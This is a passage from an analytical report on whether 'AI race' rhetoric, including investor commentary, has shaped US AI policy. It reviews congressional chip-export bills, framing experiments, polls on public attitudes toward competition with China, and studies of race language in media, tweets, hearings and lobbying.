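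SemiAnalysis and Rhodium could have had little influence on the rule's timing. Rhodium published its scenarios two weeks after the rule took effect, and SemiAnalysis published its 1.5-gigawatt estimate only after Huang's departure, when officials were already finishing the text. SemiAnalysis's earlier work may have mattered more, since Gregory Allen had cited its estimate of DeepSeek's chips to Congress in 2025. But no official is known to have cited SemiAnalysis's research as a reason for the rule, so that research has reached only publication among the four steps of influence.

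### The bills in Congress

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Many members of Congress disagreed. They had been trying since at least July to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

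On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle inside Congress by agreeing to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that the final text could appear within days. One of the chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law if they stay in the text, but they had not become law as of 5 December.

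Negotiators were also discussing the Chip Security Act, which would make it easier to check estimates like SemiAnalysis's. Within a year of becoming law, it would require exported AI chips to have a safeguard that can reveal illegal diversion, such as software that checks a chip's location or regular inspections of the buyer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out a weakness in the version that a House committee passed in March. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced, so a smuggler could bring the chips back before the inspectors arrive. Location checks would be harder to evade and would let officials count the missing chips themselves instead of relying on customs data and subscription research.

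## Surveys, experiments and text studies on the effect of race framing

The cases so far show who made claims about the AI race and what officials later did. They can't show whether the claims changed anyone's mind, because we can't observe what would have happened in 2025 without them. Researchers have come closer to answering that question with experiments that vary the message, polls on how much people care who leads, and studies of race language in large collections of text. Almost all of this work concerns the race narrative in general, not investor-oriented commentary specifically.

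### Arms-race messages tested on the public

In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a message and then ask them all the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in answers between the groups must come from the message.

The most direct test of AI race messages appeared in January 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report by a research centre then based at Oxford University. The centre had surveyed 2,000 American adults the previous June. Everyone in the experiment first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and the others read a short news article in one of three versions:

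- A senior National Security Council official wanted America to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The same warning came with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two policies. One was to spend more on military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that worsened the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if America lost some of its advantages. On average, respondents weakly supported both, and the articles did little to change their answers. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, lowering agreement with the military spending by 27%, a modest shift because agreement was already weak. The official's call to stay ahead, which most resembles investor commentary, had no clear effect on either answer.

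The race narrative may still have power, but GovAI couldn't measure it because every group, including the control group, had read about an arms race. People who have just read that leading analysts see an arms race may learn little more from reading that an official wants to win it. A test of the narrative itself would need a control group that read about AI without any mention of China.

The experiment did show that many people don't see competition and cooperation as opposites. Support for one policy was almost unrelated to support for the other (correlation −0.05). People who read Musk's warning were more likely to think they had to choose between the two.

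Two large experiments from the past year did not test race framing. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI's economic effects. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to the subject of the AI race. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China, pairs of hypothetical AI rules and asked them to choose one from each pair. The rules differed in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether government or companies ran them, and whether they were national or international.

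People chose the safety rules over the innovation rules by roughly 56% to 44%. The preference was about as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in the workplace, whereas a believer in the race narrative would expect people to put innovation first where a rival could gain a military advantage. However, nobody told participants that safety might make their country lose its lead, so the experiment doesn't test Andreessen's argument. In China, the preference for safety was too weak to distinguish from chance.

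Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, good educations and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than other people. Most officials and fund managers belong to that group, so surveys of the general public may overstate how much decision-makers care about safety.

### Emails to state legislators

One experiment did use real policymakers. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021 and invite them to a webinar. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and the rest only described the organisation. The emails also varied in subject, with some stressing technological competition and others ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert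 Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

Stories raised engagement by 34% over the plain emails, and expert information raised it by 28%. Emails about competition and ethics did equally well, so a story about China does catch legislators' attention, but no better than a story about a wrongful arrest. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this was true regardless of party.

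The researchers counted clicks on links, webinar registrations and attendance, which are signs of interest rather than agreement. The percentages are relative, so if 3 in 100 offices had responded to a plain email, a 34% increase would mean about 4 in 100. The experiment ran in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when many legislators were new to the subject. Engagement was higher in states with little experience of AI policy, so the effect may well be smaller now that legislators have heard about the race for years.

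Framing experiments on ordinary citizens reveal even less about officials. A survey respondent reads one paragraph once, without hearing a counterargument. An official may hear the same claim many times from people they trust, while colleagues and lobbyists argue the opposite. Repetition could make the real effect larger than the measured one, and opposition could make it smaller. An experiment can show that a message can influence people, but not that it influenced a particular decision.

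Still, the email experiment, unlike any case study, includes a group of officials who did not receive the message. Showing the fourth step of influence, that the decision would have been different without the claim, requires that comparison. Schiff and Schiff made it for officials' attention, but nobody has yet made it for a vote on a safety law or a decision on chip exports.

### Do Americans want to win the race?

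Polls on the AI race seem to conflict. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asks whether the public agrees with the White House that America must win and answers with "a resounding yes". But Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported that most voters would risk losing the lead in return for stricter rules. Swartz works for the polling firm Change Research, which has many Democratic clients. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) falls between the two.

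| Poll | Sample | What people rated or chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | Importance of US leadership, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more, 37% gave 10 |
| Swartz, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if US companies become less competitive | Majority in favour |
| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Majority in favour |
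| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Importance of the US being the world leader | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |

Much of the difference between the RAND and Pew results comes from the cutoff each uses for support. RAND's 72% includes people who gave US leadership 6 out of 10, while Pew's 43% leaves out everyone who called it "somewhat" important. Adding them brings Pew's figure to 77%. Both polls found at least mild support among most Americans and strong support among about two in five (37% in RAND's poll and 43% in Pew's).

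Change Research mentioned a trade-off, but RAND and Pew did not, which matters because people can want America to lead and still want something else more. Change Research's March 2025 poll found majorities for keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development, and also for stricter rules at home. The 2018 experiment likewise found that people will support two policies that an analyst would call alternatives. A politician who wants to show that the public backs the race can therefore accurately cite RAND, and an opponent can accurately cite Change Research.

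The Change Research result also has a weakness. Voters would risk "potentially" losing a lead that most of them don't think America has. In the Pew survey, 12% of adults believed the United States was more advanced in AI, while 36% named China, 18% called the two countries equal and 33% weren't sure. People who think the lead is already gone have little reason to worry about losing it. The test would be harder if Change Research first told respondents that American models were a few months ahead.

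The belief that China leads isn't new. In the 2018 survey, GovAI asked separate groups to rate the two countries' AI research, and 52% rated China's as above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% for America's. The authors suspected that news stories about China catching up were partly responsible, and worried that exaggerating China's ability could increase tensions between the two countries. Dan Ives's claim that America has taken the lead has apparently convinced few people.

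Believing that China is ahead doesn't seem to make people keener to win. In a Pew survey, 43% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic said China was ahead, compared with 30% of Republicans and people who lean Republican. But only 34% of the Democratic group thought it extremely or very important for America to lead, compared with 54% of the Republican group. The differences between women and men follow the same pattern. Party loyalty may explain some of this, because Trump has made winning the race his own cause. Older people also cared more about American leadership, with 56% of those over 65 calling it highly important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

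Sponsors' interests are another reason to be careful. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a poll in which Americans cared more about AI safeguards and copyright than about being ahead of China. The result agrees with Change Research's, but the poll's sponsor, the Human Artistry Campaign, is a coalition of creative groups that wants stronger copyright protection and whose members' work AI threatens.

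Polls measure voters' views, so they don't establish any of the four steps. But they make it less likely that officials blocked safety rules because the public demanded victory over China, since most voters choose stricter rules even when a pollster mentions the drawbacks. The race narrative probably influenced officials directly, or gave them a respectable reason for something they already wanted to do. They could ignore the polls as long as few people based their votes on AI.

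### Counting race language

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs*. It counted terms that describe AI as a contest, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The number of articles with such language grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national AI plan. As these outlets covered AI more, they wrote about more aspects of it.

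That finding is some evidence against the idea that race language has taken over. But the researchers also counted contests between companies, which are a different matter, and their study period ended before ChatGPT, the chip controls and DeepSeek.

The CSET researchers then sorted the articles by purpose. Most writers used race language to explain events, and a growing share used it to call for change or criticised the language itself. In the United States, the people who most often used it to call for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. Investors aren't listed as a separate group, although some may be among those from the technology industry.

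*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) studied who influenced whom, using 4.9 million public tweets about AI, 1,477 tweets by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles from 2017 to 2019. It used keyword lists to identify three themes: innovation, ethics and international competition. Competition rose from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about a quarter, while ethics rose from almost none to about half.

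Schiff then tested whether one group's messages jumped in the same week as another's or up to two weeks later. In a week when the public tweeted much more than usual about AI, members of Congress posted roughly 22% more tweets about it. For tweets about competition, the increase was under 4%, which could easily be due to chance, and the effect of *New York Times* coverage was just as small. Schiff suggests that policymakers may take their cues on competition from experts in military and geopolitical affairs. This is plausible but untested, because the data include no such experts. Congress also posted only 187 tweets about competition in three years, just over one a week, so the study could have missed a real influence.

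The researchers in both studies traced language to groups, which establishes the first step of influence. Schiff shows officials adopting the race narrative in public, which is close to the second step. But a member of Congress who tweets about competition with China may not have read any particular claim.

### Hearings and lobbying

Close reading can show links between speakers better than a word count can. Rachel Leach analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, for *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. She coded passages of about three lines and grouped them into themes. The three recurring ideas were that AI has enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are advancing American values against foreign rivals. She concludes that industry witnesses put forward the third idea and senators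 took it up.

Her quotations don't quite establish that order. Senator Chris Coons said at the first hearing that he was worried about Chinese AI reinforcing the Communist Party's values. She lists Nvidia's William Dally, whom she quotes on preserving America's lead, as a witness at the third hearing. Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia, who warned against copying China's approach to regulation, testified at the fifth. Coons may have heard the idea from companies before the hearings, but he could also have got it from the 2021 commission, the Pentagon or the news. None of the 21 witnesses appeared as an investor or a bank analyst.

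Studies of lobbying suggest that China is often a secondary argument. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* classifies how companies shape what the public hears and what governments do. It covers 249 cases, according to Irish Tech News' *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*. Efforts to control the story were among the most common kinds, mainly through claims that regulation stifles innovation or is just red tape. Andreessen Horowitz's letter on SB 1047 likewise has pages on costs and liability but only a few sentences on China.

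The two arguments do work together, however. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how the arms race combines economic and national security goals, and argues that this wins AI companies their government's support. The claim that regulation stifles innovation is a complaint about profits, but adding that China will benefit makes it an argument about national security.

### The study behind the Transformer article

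The fullest account of how technology companies promoted the race narrative is a May 2026 article in Transformer. It draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Coleman Snell, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned about race rhetoric in 2018. The paper traces the narrative from 2017 onward in newspaper advertisements, hearings, industry papers and government appointments.

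In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including looser copyright rules for AI training. When the plan came out in July 2025, Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for an AI conference. Sacks heard a Chinese participant complain that the plan's opening line about a race made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it is one of the few pieces of direct evidence that race language can weaken support for caution in the other country.

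The method is good at the first three steps of influence, because the writers can show what a company told officials and the reasons officials then gave. It is weak on the fourth, since the writers chose examples that fit the story and did not count the times companies lobbied without mentioning China, or mentioned it and lost.

The article discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder. The foundation works on global catastrophic risks and also funds the Tarbell Center, where the writer is a resident journalist. An account of companies using China to defeat safety laws suits a funder with those concerns. But the writer also describes how Open Philanthropy helped spread the race narrative under Biden by funding CSET, RAND and a programme that placed AI fellows in government. It had also given OpenAI $30 million. The same foundation has therefore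 funded the publishers of the Transformer article, the RAND poll and the Georgetown study, although their conclusions differ.

### Separating investors from everyone else

None of these researchers separates investor commentary from the messages of AI companies, defence officials and think tanks. That would be difficult because investors such as Marc Andreessen, Eric Schmidt and David Sacks have also funded campaigns or advised the government.

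The origin of some messages is also hidden. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a *Wired* report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. Researchers using a keyword search would count those videos as public opinion.

An experiment could avoid this problem by keeping the text the same and changing only its source. Researchers would give four groups the same paragraph on the AI race, attributing it to a bank analyst for one group and to an AI company, a defence official and a think tank for the others. A fifth group would read about AI without any mention of a race. Researchers would then ask all five groups about a specific trade-off, such as a safety test that delays each new model by two months. Adding a sentence about the analyst's financial interest would show whether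 disclosure makes readers more sceptical.

Researchers would struggle to recruit enough state legislators for a framing experiment. To detect a five-point difference in support reliably, they need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 for five groups. They can easily recruit that many members of the public, as Battiston did with 11,418 respondents, but the country has only about 7,300 state legislators, and few of them answer surveys. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of partisanship in AI policy, uses replies from 129 state legislators in 44 states. If researchers split a sample that size into two groups, they could detect only differences of about 25 points or more.

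Text studies could trace particular claims instead of general themes. Some claims are easy to recognise because they contain a distinctive figure, such as PwC's $15.7 trillion or SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts. Researchers could collect bank notes, fund letters and financial news alongside company statements, defence speeches and think-tank reports, date each one, and look for the same figure later in hearings, speeches and regulations. They would need to compare dates by day rather than by week, because an event like the DeepSeek fall prompts many people to comment at once. They would also need access to notes that banks send only to clients.

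Even a perfect trace would stop at the third step, because an official can quote a bank's figure to support a decision already made. To get further, researchers could repeat the email experiment with a bank or an investment firm as the partner. Half of the legislative offices, chosen at random, would receive the firm's research on the AI race, and the rest would receive a plain invitation. Over the next session, the researchers would record which AI bills each legislator sponsored and how they voted. This would measure only the effect of one email from one firm, and that effect is probably very small. The method wouldn't work for export controls, because a few officials in Washington make those decisions and nobody can randomly assign them to hear from Nvidia.
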